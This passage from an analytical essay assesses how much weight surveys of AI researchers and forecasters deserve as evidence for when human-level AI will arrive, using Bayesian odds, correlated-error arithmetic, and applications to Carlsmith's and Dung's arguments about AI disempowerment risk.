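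A forecaster's accuracy on near-term benchmarks is also only weak evidence for or against their HLMI date. Epoch AI compared those of the 421 forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to predict higher test scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. Someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still think HLMI is far off if they doubt that the tests measure what matters.

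On balance, the record suggests that 2047 is more likely to be too late than too early, mainly because automated research might speed up everything else. The record does not provide a corrected date, because nobody has yet observed how much automated research speeds up the slowest physical tasks.

### What a thirteen-year shift means

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. A change of thirteen years in fourteen months does not show that the forecast is worthless, because good forecasters change their minds when they get important news, such as the release of ChatGPT.

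The shift is also smaller than it sounds. A straight line between 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110 on Adamczewski's 2023 curve for HLMI gives 56% for 2060, compared with 50% in the 2022 forecast. The 2023 figure is probably a little higher, because the curve rises faster in its earlier years. So researchers became perhaps eight percentage points more confident that HLMI would exist by 2060, and this moved the 50% date a long way because the curve is fairly flat.

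There is a standard for how much a reasonable forecast should move. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin have studied forecasters who update correctly on each piece of news until they learn the answer. If such a forecaster starts at probability *p*, the squares of all her later changes should add up, on average, to:

*p*(1 − *p*)

For a forecast of 50%, this is 0.25. A change of eight points contributes 0.08², or 0.0064, so it would take about 39 changes of that size to use up the total. A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2060 has 38 years to run. An ideal forecaster could therefore change her mind by this much every year without any sign of overreacting. (The survey reached different people each time, so the comparison is only rough.)

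More worryingly, researchers did not change their forecast for publishable theorems. If they had learned that AI was closer to human level than they had thought, they should have revised their dates for difficult tasks as well. Among respondents who gave dates for fixed probabilities, the average 50% date, excluding the most extreme answers, moved about 12.5 years earlier for HLMI and about 22 years earlier for automating the job of AI researcher, but did not move for publishable theorems. The margin of error for the theorems is about seven years either way, so the survey may have missed a modest shift. Still, ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' general impression of AI far more than their view of theorem proving, where AI was about to surprise them.

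Reasonable forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will next change their minds, because if they expected to move their dates earlier next year, they should move them earlier now. Yet most revisions since 2022 have been toward earlier dates. Dates apparently moved earlier again in the 2024 survey by AI Impacts. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median year for general AI went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Croxton reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. A few years of surprisingly fast progress could produce such a run even among excellent forecasters. Forecasters may also be adjusting too little each time, in which case the next revision will probably be earlier as well.

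The shift shows that a reader in 2022 who took 2060 as an established fact, accurate to within a few years, would have been badly misled about how firm the estimate was. Reading 2047 that way would also be a mistake.

### How many opinions 1,714 answers contain

Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' combined forecasts might be informative even though individual researchers disagree so much, because averaging can cancel out errors. But errors cancel only if they are at least partly independent, and the researchers read the same papers, attend the same conferences and hear the same news.

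The philosopher Alvin Goldman made the general point in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) that agreement among experts counts as further evidence only to the extent that each expert might have noticed if the others were mistaken. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he says, their agreement adds nothing to his word, because they would have agreed whether he was right or wrong.

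AI researchers are not followers of a guru, but they don't need to copy one another to share an error. It is enough that they all learned from the same disappointments, or that they all answered the same misleading question. Statisticians measure this with a correlation *r*, which is 0 if people's errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If *n* people have errors with variance σ², and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is:

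(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For *m* people with independent errors it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people whose average would be just as accurate:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question. If the correlation between any two respondents' errors were 0.2, their answers together would be about as informative as five independent answers (1,714 / (1 + 1,713 × 0.2) ≈ 5).

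| Correlation between errors | 461 answers (2022 survey) | 1,714 answers (2023 survey) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | 1,714 |
| 0.01 | 82 | 95 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

However many people reply, the effective number of independent answers can't exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. Almost quadrupling the number of answers between 2022 and 2023 therefore did very little to make the average more accurate, unless *r* was tiny. If a typical researcher's date is wrong by about thirty years, the average of 1,714 such dates would be wrong by about nine months with independent errors, but by about thirteen years with a correlation of 0.2.

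The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the real one cannot be estimated from the survey. If everyone's date were ten years too late, the spread of answers would be the same as if the average were right. The narrow band around the published curve therefore does not account for shared error.

Errors that respondents share become visible once the predicted event happens. On the open problem in mathematics, the median of the 2024 answers was 28 years later than the actual date, and nearly the whole field was wrong in the same direction. With so many answers, a median that far off would have been practically impossible if each respondent had independently been about as likely to guess too early as too late.

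It makes sense to ask economists, historians and professional forecasters as well as AI researchers, because a mixed panel helps if its members make different mistakes. But in the 2022 tournament, the experts and the superforecasters both underestimated progress on all three benchmarks, despite their different backgrounds and ways of reasoning. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would have given results better than the superforecasters' and worse than the experts', but still too low.

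## How strong an arrival claim the surveys can support

Whether the surveys support an arrival premise depends on how much the premise asserts. Four versions cover most of what writers on AI risk have wanted to say about AI that could disempower humanity:

- There is at least a 10% chance that it will be possible by 2070.
- It will more likely than not be possible by 2070.
- It will more likely than not be possible by 2100.
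- It is nearly certain, meaning at least 95% likely, to be possible by 2100.

Anyone who thinks advanced AI is more likely than not to arrive by 2070 must also give it at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2070 and a better than even chance of arriving by 2100. But someone could be nearly certain that it will arrive by 2100 and still give it almost no chance by 2070, if they expect it in the 2090s.

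### Taking the forecasts at face value

The simplest way to use a forecast is to adopt it. The table shows which versions of the premise a reader who does so would accept, if the surveyed event is close enough to the one in the premise.

| Version of the premise | HLMI, 2023 | FAOL, 2023 | LEAP's AGI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% by 2070 | Yes (a little over 60%) | Yes (about 30%) | Yes (a little over 60%) |
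| More likely than not by 2070 | Yes | No | Yes, narrowly |
| More likely than not by 2100 | Yes (75–80%) | Just short (45–50%) | Yes (80%) |
| Nearly certain by 2100 | No | No | No |

The figures for HLMI and FAOL are linear interpolations between the values Adamczewski tabulates for each curve. The curves lie slightly above those straight lines, so the true figures are probably a few points higher.

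LEAP's experts gave their dates on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, their answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50) and 60% by 2065 (0.80 × 0.75), but multiplying group medians can mislead. For example, three experts might give AGI a 95%, 80% and 60% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50%, 90% and 75% chance of arriving by 2065. The medians are 80% and 75%, which multiply to 60%, but the experts' unconditional chances for 2065 are 47.5%, 72% and 45%, with a median of 47.5%. Multiplying the medians is exact only if the experts most confident that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest. The "yes" for LEAP at 2070 could therefore be wrong.

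The 2070 figures also vary widely with the version of the question, which the averages don't show. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median date for a 90% chance of HLMI was 2073. In the fixed-years format, the median probability of FAOL by 2073 was 10%. So a typical AI researcher's answer about the early 2070s could be 90% or 10%, depending on which questions AI Impacts sent.

The claim that advanced AI has at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2070 holds up best. In the fixed-years format, about 85% of respondents gave HLMI at least a 10% chance by 2063. In the other format, about 85% said HLMI would reach a 10% chance by 2043 or earlier. Only the FAOL answers come close to the threshold, with roughly half of respondents falling below it.

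No column supports near-certainty by 2100, although many individual respondents hold that view. When Adamczewski pooled the answers about HLMI and FAOL, a quarter of respondents put the probability of arrival by 2103 at or near 100%, while another quarter put it below 25%. A reader who completely trusts a forecast of 80% ends up at 80%. The reader could go higher by arguing that the forecasters are too cautious, or that each has separate evidence. If two people start at even odds and each reaches 80% from independent evidence, someone who combines their evidence should be at 16 to 1, or 94%. AI researchers mostly share their evidence, so their agreement does not justify an increase that large.

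### Treating the answers as evidence

Few readers should simply adopt the forecasts, because most already have some opinion about AI and some doubts about the forecasters. Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two. Let A be the arrival of the relevant AI by a stated date, and let S be the survey answers:

P(A given S) / P(not A given S) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(S given A) / P(S given not A)]

The left side is the reader's odds after seeing the survey. On the right, the first factor is the reader's odds beforehand, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the survey is as evidence.

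Suppose two readers each give the premise a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7. One thinks the survey answers are twice as likely if the premise is true as if it is false, so that reader's odds become 6 to 7, or 46%. The other thinks they are only 1.2 times as likely, so that reader's odds become 3.6 to 7, or 34%.

The starting figure has to come from somewhere other than the surveys. One source is the history of failed attempts. In a review of forecasts of transformative or general AI, Epoch AI describe a model by Tom Davidson that treats AI research since 1956 as a series of trials, all of them failures so far. If the field had a 1 in *k* chance of success in its first year and has since failed for *n* years, a simple version of the model gives this chance of success in the next *m* years:

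*m* / (*n* + *m* + *k* − 1)

By 2023, researchers had failed to build advanced AI for 67 years, and 77 years remained in the century. Setting *k* at 2 gives 77/145, or 53%, but implies that researchers in 1956 had an even chance of succeeding that year. Setting *k* at 300, which implies a first-year chance of 1 in 300, gives 77/443, or about 17%. Davidson's own model, which also accounts for growth in computing power and the number of researchers, gives 20% by 2100.

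Epoch AI put the 2022 AI Impacts forecast for HLMI at 74% by 2100. Someone who moves from 20% to that figure multiplies the odds by about 11. This treats the survey as very strong evidence, even though adopting a forecast can look like modesty. The next table shows the likelihood ratio a reader would need to reach each threshold.

| Starting probability | To reach 10% | To reach 50% | To reach 95% |
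|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.4 | 49 | 931 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 19 | 361 |
| 20% | Already there | 4 | 76 |
| 30% | Already there | 2.3 | 44 |

### What should set the ratio

The ratio depends on how differently researchers would have answered if HLMI were not going to exist by 2100. Suppose a reader thinks a survey as optimistic as the one in 2023 had a 60% chance of occurring if HLMI will exist by then, and a 30% chance if it won't. The ratio is then 2. If the reader thinks any product as impressive as ChatGPT would have excited researchers in either case, the second figure might be 50%, and the ratio falls to 1.2.

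One past survey helps a little in estimating the second figure. In 1972, a majority of Michie's respondents probably expected adult human-level computing by 2022, and it had not arrived by then. So researchers can predict a date that turns out to be too early. But that is one case, and there is no case in which human-level AI did arrive to compare it with, so the ratio has to remain a judgement.

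Shared errors, sensitivity to wording and the imperfect match between HLMI and dangerous AI bring the ratio closer to 1. The ratio also depends on the date in the claim. Researchers in 2023 may well have seen signs of HLMI if it is coming in the 2040s, but the field would have looked almost the same that year whether HLMI were coming in 2095 or 2105. The answers are therefore better evidence about whether HLMI is decades or centuries away than about whether it will arrive before or after 2100.

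A reader also has to take all the survey answers into account. For example, if the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) alone would double the odds, the later forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) might multiply them by 0.8, so together they would multiply the odds by 1.6. Someone who has heard only the 2047 date for HLMI would double the odds without realizing that they had left out the FAOL forecasts.

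### Counting the same evidence twice

Most people who consult a survey already know something about AI. They may have seen charts of the growth in computing power, or used a recent model at work. The respondents knew such things as well, and their answers partly report them. If E is the evidence that a reader has already used, the correct calculation is:

odds after E and S = starting odds × [P(E given A) / P(E given not A)] × [P(S given A and E) / P(S given not A and E)]

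The last factor is how much the answers favour arrival once the reader has taken E into account. Suppose a reader starts at 20% for arrival by 2100 and decides that compute trends triple the odds, which raises the probability to 43%. Suppose also that the survey would double the odds for someone who knew nothing about the trends. If the researchers had entirely separate reasons for their answers, the reader should move to 60%. If they were only extending the same trends, the reader should stay at 43%. If their reasons partly overlapped with the trends, and the survey still multiplied the odds by 1.4, the reader should move to 51%. Whether the reader should think arrival by 2100 is more likely than not can therefore depend on how much of the researchers' evidence the reader already had.

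Epoch AI's review calls forecasts from explicit models roughly "prior-forming" and forecasts from people's judgement roughly "posterior-forming", because people may already have taken the models into account. A survey answer is an overall judgement of the second kind, so adding it to a model as if it were new evidence risks counting the model twice.

Someone reading the 2023 survey in December 2026 knows how AI has developed since, including the open mathematical problems it has solved, so much of what the respondents knew about the state of the field is now out of date. Their sense of which abilities are hard to build may still be useful, though their forecasts for mathematics make even that doubtful. LEAP's answers are only seven months old, but the panelists had seen most of the same progress as the reader, so treating their answers as new evidence risks counting that progress twice. The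 same risk applies to the thirteen-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, since anyone who has already revised their view because of ChatGPT should not revise it again because researchers did the same.

### The case for giving the surveys substantial weight

The main reason to take AI researchers' forecasts seriously is their technical knowledge. Grace and colleagues call the forecasts "one important piece of the puzzle", to be combined with trend extrapolation, economic models and professional forecasts. The figures for 2100 also agree across different questionnaires, definitions and kinds of forecaster. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave HLMI about an 80% chance of arriving by then, and LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave AGI about the same chance. A reader who starts at 20% for arrival by 2100 needs a likelihood ratio of only 4 to reach even odds.

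The FAOL answers are the hardest thing for this view to explain. Anyone who defers to researchers should also accept their estimates that the automation of all occupations has about a 30% chance of happening by 2070 and a little under a 50% chance by 2100. A defender can reply that respondents misunderstood the FAOL question, perhaps by forecasting adoption instead of feasibility. But the respondents' authority supports both sets of answers equally, so the defender is using their own judgment to choose the more sensible set, and that choice determines whether they conclude that arrival by 2070 is more likely than not.

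Pooling the answers to the two questions avoids having to choose between them. Adamczewski's pooled median reaches 50% in 2073, so it is slightly below 50% in 2070, and it is not far below 80% in 2100. Someone who gives the surveys substantial weight can therefore use them to support the premise that advanced AI will arrive by 2100. To support arrival by 2070, they would first have to show that the answers to the HLMI question are more reliable.

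### Ruling out confident dismissal

A more cautious reader might use the surveys only against people who think advanced AI has almost no chance of arriving this century. On this view, the exact percentages matter much less than the fact that thousands of people who build AI systems were free to call the idea hopeless, and most did not.

Even a crude survey could have revealed a consensus that some barrier makes human-level AI impossible. If someone asked physicists for the chance of a perpetual motion machine by 2070, nearly all would answer zero, whether the question mentioned tasks, occupations, years or probabilities. AI researchers gave very different answers. Those answers would be very surprising if the field knew of such a barrier, so they are good evidence that it knows of none. They are much weaker evidence against a barrier that nobody has discovered yet.

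A sceptic can object that unreliable answers cannot shift the burden of proof. If the same population can give 10% or 90% for the same year depending on how the question is phrased, a person who says 2% does not obviously have to justify disagreeing with it. This objection seems right as far as the numbers go.

Someone who puts the chance of advanced AI arriving within decades at 2% is also making a strong claim, and, as Carlsmith argues, the difficulty of forecasting does not justify it. The sceptic needs a positive reason, such as an argument that current methods cannot work and that nobody will find better ones for half a century. This burden of proof comes mainly from the confidence of the claim. The surveys add to it by making it very hard to defend the claim on the grounds that experts know advanced AI can't be built.

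A different weakness of the cautious view is that the surveys may be unnecessary to support it. Epoch AI's review covers three models based on broad historical patterns rather than the details of current AI. One is Davidson's, another extrapolates the rate of important discoveries in the field, and the third estimates how often the world economy has shifted to a much faster mode of growth. They give probabilities of 20%, 15% and 21% by 2100. Interpolating between their figures for 2050 and 2100 gives roughly 11% to 15% by 2070. The models are speculative, and the events they forecast are not exactly HLMI, but a reader could use any of them to reach 10% by 2070 without the surveys.

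### Giving the surveys almost no weight

The opposite view is that anyone who wants to know when advanced AI will arrive can examine computing costs, test results and the remaining obstacles directly, and that asking researchers adds noise to this evidence. A good measuring instrument gives similar readings of the same thing, but the AI Impacts questions about tasks and occupations produced dates 69 years apart. The respondents' forecast about solving an open mathematical problem was also wrong by decades.

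People who work on forecasting seem to have some sympathy with this view. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five judgement-based forecasts by how much they trusted each, they gave the 2022 AI Impacts survey 8%, the smallest share. They gave 40% to Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, and 23% to Metaculus. The rest went to two individuals who had studied the question at length, Ajeya Cotra (17%) and Holden Karnofsky (12%).

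A reader who discards the surveys falls back on whatever they would otherwise believe about when AI will arrive, which need not be a later date. For someone who relies on Davidson's model, that is a 20% probability of arrival by 2100, so compared with adopting the surveys, discarding them favours later arrival. For someone who relies on Cotra's model of computing power, which Epoch AI put at 78% by 2100, discarding them changes almost nothing. Among the five judgement-based forecasts, the survey gave the lowest probability of arrival by 2050, at 40%, compared with 44% to 63% for the others, so dropping it would move the group's average towards earlier arrival.

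The reason for discarding the surveys also matters. Answers that are only noise give no reason to correct the forecasts in either direction, but if critics object that researchers have recently been wrong, the direction of the errors is evidence. A critic who cites Todd on how much AI experts have recently underestimated progress has little basis for concluding that AI will arrive later than researchers think, although the forecasts for laundry and truck driving give some support for that conclusion about physical work.

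Losing a source of evidence should often make a reader less certain in both directions. For example, a reader who gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2040, 50% by 2060 and 85% by 2100, and who then stops trusting the surveys, might move to 20%, 50% and 70%. The median year is still 2060, but the chances of arrival by 2040 and of arrival after 2100 have both doubled. This wider uncertainty makes near-certainty about arrival by 2100 harder to defend, but it also gives the reader more reason to prepare early.

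Anyone who gives the surveys no weight can't consistently cite them against the claim that advanced AI will arrive within decades. If researchers' opinions about the future of AI are worthless as evidence, the doubts about scaling in the AAAI's survey can't be used against Dung.

For a reader who starts from base rates and has not followed AI closely, the surveys seem to justify applying a factor of between 1.5 and 2 to the odds of arrival by 2100. A starting probability of 20% would rise to between 27% and 33%, still well below even odds. A reader who has already considered compute trends and the past three years of progress should use a factor much closer to 1.

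### Carlsmith's 65% and Dung's flat claim

Carlsmith gives his arrival premise a probability of about 65% by 2070, so the surveys can support it to a degree. The current forecasts for HLMI and LEAP's AGI are close to his figure, while the forecast for FAOL is less than half of it. Since APS systems may arrive before HLMI, his figure can be higher than all three forecasts without contradicting them.

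His conclusions depend little on the surveys. If the surveys had doubled his odds, his arrival estimate without them would have been 48%, and his original 5% estimate of the risk of catastrophe would have been 3.7%, with his other premises unchanged. If they had multiplied his odds by 1.2, the two estimates would have been 61% and 4.7%. Since he says the survey numbers deserve little weight, the smaller change is more realistic.

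The weakest version of the premise changes Carlsmith's estimate much more. A reader who accepted only a 10% chance of arrival by 2070, and kept the rest of his probabilities, would put the risk of catastrophe at about 0.8%. Showing that confident dismissal is unreasonable therefore falls far short of establishing his conclusion, although some people would consider even that risk worth a good deal of effort to reduce.

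Dung states P1 without a probability. In everyday speech, people often say flatly that something is true when they are 80% sure of it, for example that a friend will be home this evening. But in an argument with several premises, the risks of error accumulate. P5 is nearly true by definition, which leaves four premises that could be false. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the conclusion has less than even odds on this argument. With P1 at 80%, the other three would have to average about 85% for disempowerment to be more likely than not.

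Even 80% is a high estimate for P1, because it is LEAP's figure for AGI, and AGI might be unable to overpower humanity. A reader who gives AGI a 70% chance of being able to do so would put P1 at 56% (0.8 × 0.7), plus some probability for dangerous AI that falls short of AGI. That is enough to call P1 more likely than not by 2100, if the reader trusts LEAP's panel rather than the FAOL answers, but not enough to state P1 as a premise without qualification.

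Dung also invites readers to assign P1 their own probability, and the surveys are more useful to readers who do. But the surveys cannot simply be added to his main argument for P1, because the researchers had watched the same language models improve with scale. A reader whom that argument has already brought to 60% should adjust only for what else the researchers knew. If that justifies multiplying the odds by 1.2, P1 rises to 64%.
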